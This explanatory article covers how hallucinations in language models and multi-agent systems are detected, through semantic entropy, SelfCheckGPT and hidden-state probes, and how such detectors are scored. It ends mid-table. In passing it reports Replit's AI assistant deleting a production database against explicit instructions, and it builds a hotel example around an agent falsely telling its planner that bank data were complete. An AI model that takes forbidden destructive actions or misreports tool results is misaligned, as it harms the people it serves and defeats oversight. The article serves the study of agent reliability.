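# Hallucination detection in language models and the reliability of agent systems

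## What hallucination detectors do and what agent systems ask of them

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call content a hallucination when a model states it or acts on it even though it is false or the model's evidence does not support it. A hallucination detector is a method that scores or labels such content, while the model is generating it or afterwards. Developers first built detectors to judge a single answer to a single question. Language models now also work as agents that search databases, edit files and make bookings over many steps. A false statement partway through can lead to a wrong action, so developers would like the same detectors to catch it.

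*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with material the model has been given, such as its instructions, a document or a search result. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the agency approved it in 2019. A sentence can be true and still unfaithful, as when a model silently corrects a mistake in the text it is summarising. Faithfulness matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents get most of the facts they need, such as an account balance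 or the contents of a file, from their tools rather than their training.

Models hallucinate partly for statistical reasons. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in text that doesn't mark statements as true or false. Spelling errors disappear with more training because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a pet's birthday as an example of a fact that follows no pattern, so a model can only guess at it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a lower bound on the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts. If a pretrained model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, the bound is close to the share of these facts that appear exactly once in that text. The experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) fit the bound and also show a way to avoid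 it. Deliberately shifting a model's probabilities towards facts it had learned well made it hallucinate less.

Further training could also teach a model to say that it does not know. Most tests discourage this because they count only right answers, and a guess is sometimes right. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead despite its much higher error rate.

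### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, choosing an action and reading the result before it chooses the next. The action is often a tool call, which is a request to run outside software with arguments that the agent fills in. The software's output is called the observation. A multi-agent system consists of several agents with separate roles that pass messages and results to one another.

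Suppose a hotel manager asks an agent system to cancel every August booking whose deposit did not arrive by 1 May. A planner, a payments agent and a bookings agent share the work.

1. The planner asks the payments agent for a list of unpaid bookings.
2. The payments agent calls a search tool with the arguments "August" and "deposit missing". The observation lists bookings 114 and 131, and adds a warning that the bank data for 30 April have not loaded.
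3. The payments agent tells the planner that 114 and 131 are unpaid and that the bank data are complete.
4. On the planner's instruction, the bookings agent calls the cancellation tool for both. The observation reads "2 cancelled".
5. The planner reports to the manager that the system has cancelled two unpaid bookings.

The guest with booking 131 had paid on 30 April.

The trajectory is the ordered record of these steps, with the reasoning, actions and observations in each. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as an agent, a thought, an action and an observation. It defines a thought or action as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the earlier observations, the task specification or the agent's role. Step 3 is hallucinated under this definition because the payments agent had just read that the data were incomplete. But the planner's closing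 report agrees with every message the planner received, so a detector that compared the report only with those messages would find nothing wrong.

### Where agents hallucinate

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, takes in the result, updates its memory and starts again. In a multi-agent system, it also sends messages. The survey sorts hallucinations by the part of the loop in which they arise.

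- In reasoning, the agent produces a plausible plan that is logically flawed or lacks support. The planner might schedule the cancellations before the payment check.
- In execution, the agent picks a tool that does not exist or does not fit, invents or omits arguments, or reports an action that never happened. The bookings agent might cancel a booking number that appears nowhere in the records.
- In perception, the agent's internal observation departs from its actual surroundings, through a faulty sensor or poor encoding of an image or sound. The payments agent might misread a scanned bank statement.
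- In memory, the agent retrieves something irrelevant or outdated, or stores something wrongly. It might apply last year's deadline.
- In communication, inaccurate or invented information passes between agents as if it were reliable, as in step 3.

Lin and colleagues use the word "hallucination" broadly. They include failing cameras and redundant messages among the causes, and some of their reasoning cases are simply bad plans. Badave and colleagues gave the people who labelled their trajectories a narrower definition, under which a failed task does not count without clear evidence of fabrication, and neither does mere repetition. The narrower definition is more useful for judging detectors, since a bad plan may contain no statement that any evidence contradicts.

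Lin and colleagues found far less work on detecting agent hallucinations than on reducing them, and comparatively little on detecting them in memory and communication. They say this is because the final output depends on so many intermediate computations that an error deep in the system is hard to trace. The hotel's error is one of these less-studied kinds.

### What reliability requires of a detector

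The detectors in use fall into three broad families, all reviewed in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026). One family samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them. Semantic entropy, for example, compares their meanings. Another reads the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes to produce each word, for example with a small classifier called a probe. A third checks the output against evidence such as retrieved documents, database records or tool results.

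None of these methods was designed around the reliability of a whole system, which involves more than whether its statements are true. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define reliability. A reliable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), copes with rephrased instructions and failing tools (robustness), gives usable signs of when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited damage when it fails (safety). They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

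Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant while a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable when it works alone. They cite the coding platform Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A hallucination detector can do little to improve an agent's consistency. It can help with predictability by flagging runs that are likely to be wrong, and with safety if it stops some of them in time.

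"In time" means before an action that nobody can undo. At the hotel, the warning has to come between steps 3 and 4, because after the cancellation the room may go to another guest. Even a perfect verdict on the finished trajectory would come too late to prevent the cancellation, though it would help the manager apologize and perhaps improve the system.

The warning also has to identify the right step. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat finding the responsible step as a separate task from judging whether a trajectory is bad, because early errors spread into later steps that are sound in themselves. They look for the root step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the result right. Correcting step 3 could have prevented the cancellation of booking 131, but rewriting the planner's report in step 5 would not undo it.

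All this checking produces false alarms, and each one halts the work or calls in a person. The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the task. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps will, if its mistakes are independent, interrupt about 18% of flawless 20-step trajectories. Staff who are interrupted needlessly that often will probably start approving flagged steps without checking them.

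### How to score a detector

Take 100 trajectories, of which 20 contain a hallucination. A detector flags 24 of them, 16 rightly.

| | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16/24 or 0.67. Recall is the share of hallucinated trajectories that the detector flags, here 16/20 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. It equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 32/(32 + 8 + 4) or 0.73.

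Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. The detector in the table wrongly flags 10% of sound trajectories. If only 20 in 1,000 trajectories are hallucinated, it will still catch 16 of them, but it will also raise 98 false alarms, so its precision drops to 0.14.

Many detectors give a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the user decides how high a score should trigger an alarm. The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The 20 bad and 80 good trajectories form 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 means that the detector ranks 1,440 of them correctly if there are no ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a hotel cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it picks.

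Calibration is how closely a detector's scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. In Kalai and Vempala's example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The common measure is expected calibration error. Pesaranghader and Li describe sorting the cases into bins by stated probability, finding the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose the detector gave its 24 flagged trajectories a 0.90 probability of hallucination and the other 76 a probability of 0.05. The observed frequencies are 0.67 and 0.053, so the gaps are 0.23 and nearly zero, and the weighted average is about 0.06.

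A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If it assigned a probability of 0.20 to every trajectory, and that was the true rate, it would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, but on the general assistant tasks their ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they were worse.

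F1 also has a weakness that matters a good deal for agents. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that a detector with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. If a share *b* of *n* trajectories is bad and the detector flags *c* of the *n* at random, then on average *bc* flags are right, and the expected F1 is 2*bc*/(*bn* + *c*). This grows with *c*, so it is highest when the detector flags all *n*, at 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

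If 20 of 100 trajectories are bad, flagging every trajectory gives an F1 of 0.33, far below the 0.73 of the detector in the table. If 80 are bad, flagging every trajectory gives an F1 of 0.89. The detector, still catching 80% of the bad trajectories and wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones, would make 64 correct flags and 2 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.88, slightly lower than flagging everything.

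Agent benchmarks often contain a high proportion of bad cases. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 industrial trajectories in Trajel, a dataset assembled by Badave and colleagues. Flagging every trajectory therefore gives an F1 of 0.812, with an AUROC of 0.5. The three classifiers they trained did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.69, yet their F1 scores were all below 0.60. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to assess the trajectories) scored an F1 of 0.855, only 0.043 higher than flagging everything.

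Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and sound classes. Of their 693 trajectories, 443 are hallucinated, so a detector that flags every trajectory scores 0.78 on the hallucinated class but zero on the sound class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.39. A macro-F1 from their benchmark is therefore not comparable with an F1 from Trajel, even though both papers label the column "F1".

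## Semantic entropy: comparing the meanings of repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. It needs no reference documents or labelled examples of hallucinations, so developers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Its standard form comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

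Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. They define these as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that rerunning the model with a different random seed may produce a different claim. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The paper excludes errors learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

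### From answers to a score

The method has three steps.

1. The model answers the question several times, ten in the main experiments. It does so at a temperature of 1, a setting at which it picks each word roughly in proportion to the probability it gives that word. It also answers once at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks the likeliest word. That last answer is the one under test.
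2. A language model sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. The question counts as part of the context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match when the question was about the capital of France. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
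3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked what year a hotel opened. Six answers mean 1987, three mean 1989 and one means 1992. These groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten answers meant 1987, the entropy would be 0. If they meant ten different years, it would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

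Unlike older measures, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. A program that compared the answers as text would treat "1987", "It opened in 1987" and "The hotel opened in 1987" as three different answers. A model that gave the correct year every time could then get a high entropy score just because its wording varied.

The example counts the answers in each group, which Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete version. Their standard version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version performed about as well and also works on commercial models that return only text.

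The score describes the question, so it is the same for every answer. In the hotel example, it is 0.90 whether the model replies 1987 or 1992, even though 1987 may be correct. A high score is therefore a sign that the model does not know the answer, and a user can respond by looking it up.

Grouping can also go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Although the full date entails the year, the year does not entail the full date, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

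### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered trivia, general-knowledge and biomedical questions, real Google queries and simple mathematical word problems. GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Showing a model its own sampled answers and asking whether the chosen one was true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training data, so it avoids this problem, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

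An AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the right answer had the higher semantic entropy. Some of the wrong answers were mistakes the model made consistently, which the method isn't designed to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations. For a user who wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason, 0.79 is still the relevant figure.

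Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these from the models, which made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The experiments therefore measured factual hallucinations in answers from memory, not the faithfulness hallucinations that matter more for agents.

Longer texts need a different procedure, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 minor public figures and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might have answered. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and a program computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim. The claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions.

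This method did better than two simpler checks in which GPT-4 judged its own claims. It required 18 new answers per claim, and Farquhar and colleagues report that poorly targeted questions were the main source of errors.

### SelfCheckGPT

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in early 2023, before the *Nature* paper, and soon afterwards *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) described a related method of comparing samples for longer texts. Manakul and colleagues reason that a model that has learned about Lionel Messi will call him a footballer every time, but that for "John Smith" many professions are possible and the model may pick a different one on each run.

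SelfCheckGPT scores a text sentence by sentence. The model that wrote the text writes 20 more from the same prompt. In the most accurate of the five variants, a language model then answers yes or no to whether each new text supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of "no" answers, so if 15 of the 20 texts fail to support it, it scores 0.75. Unlike semantic entropy, this score applies to a particular statement, so sentences in the same text can have different scores.

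Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, containing 1,908 sentences that people had checked by hand. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The best variant scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences. This should be compared with the 73.0 expected from random scoring, since 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. GPT-3's own word probabilities scored up to 87.5.

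A harder test was to find wholly invented sentences in biographies that were only partly invented. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scoring. The result rose to 65.3 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, a change that had made almost no difference on the easier task. A model's other answers can apparently replace evidence for checking whether a text is broadly made up, but they work much less well for finding one false sentence among true ones, which is how an agent's false statements more often appear.

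### The cost of sampling

For one short question, semantic entropy requires ten extra answers. The program then compares nine pairs if all ten answers mean the same thing, or 45 if they all differ, and checks each pair for entailment in both directions. Scoring every step of a 20-step agent this way would require 200 extra generations and up to 1,800 entailment checks.

Drawing fewer answers makes the score crude. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two samples will agree 46% of the time, and the discrete score will be 0. Otherwise it will be 0.69. The score is therefore always below the true value of 0.90, and on average far below it.

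Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to get more information from each sample. Their program starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrows it with every answer. It counts answers, as the discrete score does, but it also uses the number of different meanings that similar questions tend to produce, which it learns from 200 training prompts, and the probability that the model gave to each exact answer. If the model gave "1987" a probability of 0.97, the group of answers meaning 1987 must have at least that probability, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is close to zero. The program also estimates the margin of error of its entropy estimate, and it can draw more samples for questions where that margin is wide.

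On average, the program needed 59% as many samples as the older estimators to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was largest for very small samples. On the trivia dataset with LLaMA 2, the AUROC was 0.737 with two answers per question, against 0.670 for counting, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The next section covers another way to reduce sampling, which is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal states during a single answer.

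Better estimation doesn't change what the score measures. If a model gives a false answer with a probability of 0.97, the entropy is near zero, and Ciosek and colleagues' program will efficiently estimate that low value.

### Errors that a model repeats

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, the same as ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are systematic.

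Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science, they measured how well several detectors could distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

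Scores below 0.5 are worse than guessing. They occur because a self-consistent error has almost no entropy, whereas some correct answers vary a little from sample to sample and so look riskier. This result is almost true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their consistency and then tested a detector that measures inconsistency. It is more informative that the other detectors also got worse. For instance, the average probability of the words in an answer had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63 on self-consistent errors. Classifiers trained on internal states held up best but also lost accuracy.

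Tan and colleagues also counted errors by model size in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues in stronger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. However, these models are from 2024, and Tan and colleagues do not know what causes the self-consistent errors. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be responsible.

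*The Alignment Tax*, by the independent researcher Liu (2026), offers evidence for the role of later training. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Every answer to those questions scores zero, so the AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 only reduced this share to 38%.

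After its developers trained it to follow instructions, Qwen3-14B gave a single group of answers for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% before. In another model, most of the change came with direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. The effect varies widely between developers, and the figures for four other tuned models ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%. A single group is desirable when the answer is right but harmful when it is wrong, and a test built around misconceptions probably has more of these wrong answers than ordinary questions do.

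In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found that semantic entropy tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. The test used five samples from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and covered only 600 responses, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

One remedy is to use a second model. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models by adding a classifier that read a second model's internal states. Ten samples from one model cannot provide this kind of independence. Several agents that run on the same model and agree with each other may not provide it either, a case discussed further in the section on chains of agents.

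The payments agent at the hotel, which falsely reported that the bank data were complete, illustrates the difference. Suppose the developer had made the agent write that message ten times. If nine versions had mentioned the missing data and one had not, the entropy would have been 0.33, perhaps enough to trigger an alarm. If the agent consistently omits warnings from its summaries, all ten versions would have called the data complete, and the entropy would have been 0. In both cases, comparing the message with the tool result would have exposed the error.

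### Errors that follow other errors

A language model generates each part of a long answer based on what it has already written, so one false claim can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how such errors accumulate within an answer and argued that semantic entropy detects this accumulation poorly. In the study, open models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers from memory. In the main experiments, Claude searched the web and then labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

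Errors became more common towards the end of answers. On a set of general-knowledge prompts, the share of Qwen3-32B's claims that were unsupported rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, the share rose from 63% to roughly 72%, a relative increase of 14%. The paper's title refers to this relative increase, which is steeper in larger models. Qwen3-32B still had a much lower error rate at the end of its answers than Qwen3-0.6B had at the start.

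Errors also clustered within answers. In Qwen3-8B's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%. To reduce the influence of hard topics, Chakrabarti excluded answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. This does not remove that influence completely, because an answer can move from a well-known part of its subject to an obscure one, where errors would cluster even if none caused another.

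#### Bias and risk

To explain the runs, Chakrabarti compares the model with a larger one, called the oracle. At each point in the text, both models assign probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, to tokens, which may be parts of words). For each word *x*, the disagreement is δ(*x*) = log *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*), where *p*<sub>M</sub> is the model's probability and *p*<sub>O</sub> is the oracle's. It is positive if the model assigns the word a higher probability than the oracle does.

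The bias is the average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and measures how far the model overrates its candidates on average. The risk is the variance of δ. It is high when the oracle rates some candidates as reasonable and others as very bad, because the result then depends heavily on which one the model draws. The mean square of δ equals the bias squared plus the risk, an algebraic identity that holds for any two models.

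Suppose a model gives two years for the hotel's opening a probability of 0.5 each. The table shows three possible oracles. In the last two rows, the oracle gives its remaining probability to other words.

| Oracle's probabilities for the two years | Bias | Risk | Model's own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 and 0.078 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.69 |

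The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so anything a program could calculate from them is also the same. Only the oracle's column shows that the model is about to take a risk in the third case. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use samples from the model's own distribution, so by this argument they cannot detect that risk.

The argument's algebra is correct, but it proves less about detectors than it may seem to. The bias also depends on the oracle, as the first two rows show, and the truth of a claim depends on the world. Neither the oracle nor the world is part of the model's distribution. Semantic entropy still predicts errors fairly well, because a model's answers tend to vary in meaning when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A score can correlate with a quantity that cannot be calculated from it, so experiments have to establish whether semantic entropy tracks the risk.

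In Chakrabarti's own measurements, the model's uncertainty about the next word rose together with the bias and the risk at the first unsupported claim in an answer. The uncertainty then fell halfway back to its usual level within one token, while the risk took about three to five tokens. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the model has adopted a false premise, it can continue fluently from it, so it no longer appears uncertain even though the oracle still rates the text as doubtful.

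An experiment supports the idea that the risk helps cause later errors. At points of strong disagreement, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's probabilities to shrink the risk while keeping the bias fixed. For Qwen3-8B, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%, and across six models it fell by between 35% and 74%. Some models contributed only about 20 answers each, and the figures are for the best of several settings, chosen afterwards. The procedure also requires the larger model at every word. Chakrabarti therefore presents the results as an upper limit on what such a control could achieve.

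#### What semantic entropy registered

Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims made by four Qwen3 models. The table compares first fabrications with those that directly followed another fabrication.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean score, first | Mean score, following | Difference | Number, first | Number, following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% | 763 | 4,588 |
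| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% | 650 | 1,448 |

Scores were 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that followed another fabrication than for those that didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Fabrications that followed another were also nearly four times as common (10,900 versus 2,858). That total depends heavily on the smallest model, where the ratio was six to one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was just over two to one.

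Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy "goes blind" after the first error, but the table does not establish this because it contains only false claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and it could do this well even when false claims score low, if true claims score lower still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true claims averaged 0.20 near a first fabrication and 0.05 later in a run of errors. False claims averaged 0.255 at the first error and 0.167 later, so the detector would probably separate true from false better in the later part of the answer. The paper does not report how semantic entropy scored the supported claims. Its AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 is for a different marker of unsupported text, which relies on the oracle. Chakrabarti acknowledges that a direct comparison of detectors on these claims has not yet been done.

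A developer would normally set one alarm threshold for a whole answer. Because later fabrications score lower, a threshold that caught most first fabrications would probably miss more of the later ones.

Chakrabarti's adaptation of semantic entropy may also explain part of the drop. The program took 25 complete answers to the same prompt and sorted them by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If no answer mentions the claim, all 25 fall into the third group and the entropy is 0. The best variant of SelfCheckGPT would treat the same omission as a lack of support and give the claim a score close to 1. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem when checking biographies by asking questions aimed at each claim. Claims that build on an earlier fabrication may well appear in no other answer, in which case a low entropy score would reflect their absence and not the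 model's confidence.

The semantic entropy results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those developers now use as agents. The models answered only in English and from memory. Chakrabarti excluded code, dialogue, reasoning chains and text based on sources, and did not test agents.

For an agent, the result would depend heavily on where the developer started resampling. Chakrabarti's 25 answers all started from the prompt, so they did not inherit the first false claim. At the hotel, the developer could use less computation by having the planner write its closing report ten times with the payments agent's false message still in its context. All ten reports would probably say that the system had cancelled two unpaid bookings, giving an entropy of zero. Starting again from the manager's request would give the payments agent another chance to report the missing data.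 However, this means resampling whole trajectories, which a later section examines, and it would need a copy of the booking system in which cancellations have no effect.

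## Probes: reading internal states, from answers to tool calls

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's output is wrong, using the numbers the model computes while writing it. Semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers to estimate how unsure a model is, while a probe is meant to get similar information from a single answer.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe takes the hidden state **h** from one layer at one token and computes

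*p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

To compute **w**·**h**, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results. It then adds *b* and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.5 with *b* = −0.6, the total would be 0.5 and the probe would estimate a 0.62 probability of error. Training leaves the language model unchanged and sets **w** and *b* so that *p* is high for outputs labelled wrong and low for outputs labelled right.

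The labels are usually the hardest part to get. For trivia they come from an answer key, for longer texts from people or a web search, and for tool calls from a reference call that is known to be right. The developer also has to pick which layer and token to probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on natural-language benchmarks and found the strongest signal in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. The signal may be weaker in the last layers because they are mostly involved in choosing the next word. Developers often probe the last token of the answer, because its hidden state can reflect everything before it.

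A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway. Scoring a token of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 extra multiplications, compared with the roughly eight billion the model uses to produce it. The probe can also run while the model is still writing, so a program could stop a bad tool call before it is sent.

### From short answers to long ones

Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a classifier trained on a model's hidden states could detect when the model was producing false statements. These probes need examples labeled right or wrong, and they may learn patterns specific to the training questions, such as which subjects the model is bad at.

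Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used semantic entropy instead of correctness as the training label. They computed the semantic entropy of a model's answers to each training question, divided the questions into high and low, and trained a probe to predict the group from a single answer. This requires ten samples per question during training but none afterwards, and it needs no answer key. On question sets like those used in training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar sets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, though still below that of semantic entropy itself. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer.

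A probe that approximates semantic entropy presumably also misses errors that a model repeats every time. Probes trained on correctness did better on these errors in Tan and colleagues' tests.

Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single score per answer can't show which statements are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored every token instead. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity in the training answers as supported or not. The labels were fairly noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered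 entities.

An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, since the error in "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits. On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. Training small additions to the model's own layers along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90 but slightly changed how the model writes. This version found 72% of the invented entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

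Obeso and colleagues do not consider that reliable enough for production. When they made a model withhold any answer in which a token scored too high, achieving a meaningful drop in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Their probes also target facts about the world, and were not trained to detect when a statement contradicts a document or tool result in the model's context, or falsely connects two real entities.

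### A single tool call

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It counts five errors as hallucinated calls: calling a tool that does not exist, choosing an unsuitable tool, supplying invalid arguments, leaving out required arguments, and bypassing the tool altogether, for example by writing "2 cancelled" without contacting the booking system.

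The Amazon researchers built five agents for arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping, using data from Glaive, a public collection of tool-using conversations. They removed the correct call from each conversation and had the model write its own. If the tool's name or the arguments differed from the original after standardising the format, they labelled the call hallucinated. This method is quick, but, as they acknowledge, it also penalises different calls that would have worked.

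Their method takes the final layer's hidden states at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments (averaged) and at the closing bracket. A small neural network with 512 hidden units, slightly more complex than the formula above, turns them into a probability. The choice of places seems to matter little, since ten ways of combining the final layer's hidden states, tested on Qwen-7B, all gave an AUROC of about 0.72.

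For comparison, Healy and colleagues ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed. They measured agreement in two ways that gave almost identical results, so the table gives only the first. Precision and recall are for hallucinated calls.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls hallucinated | 24% | 43% | 17% |
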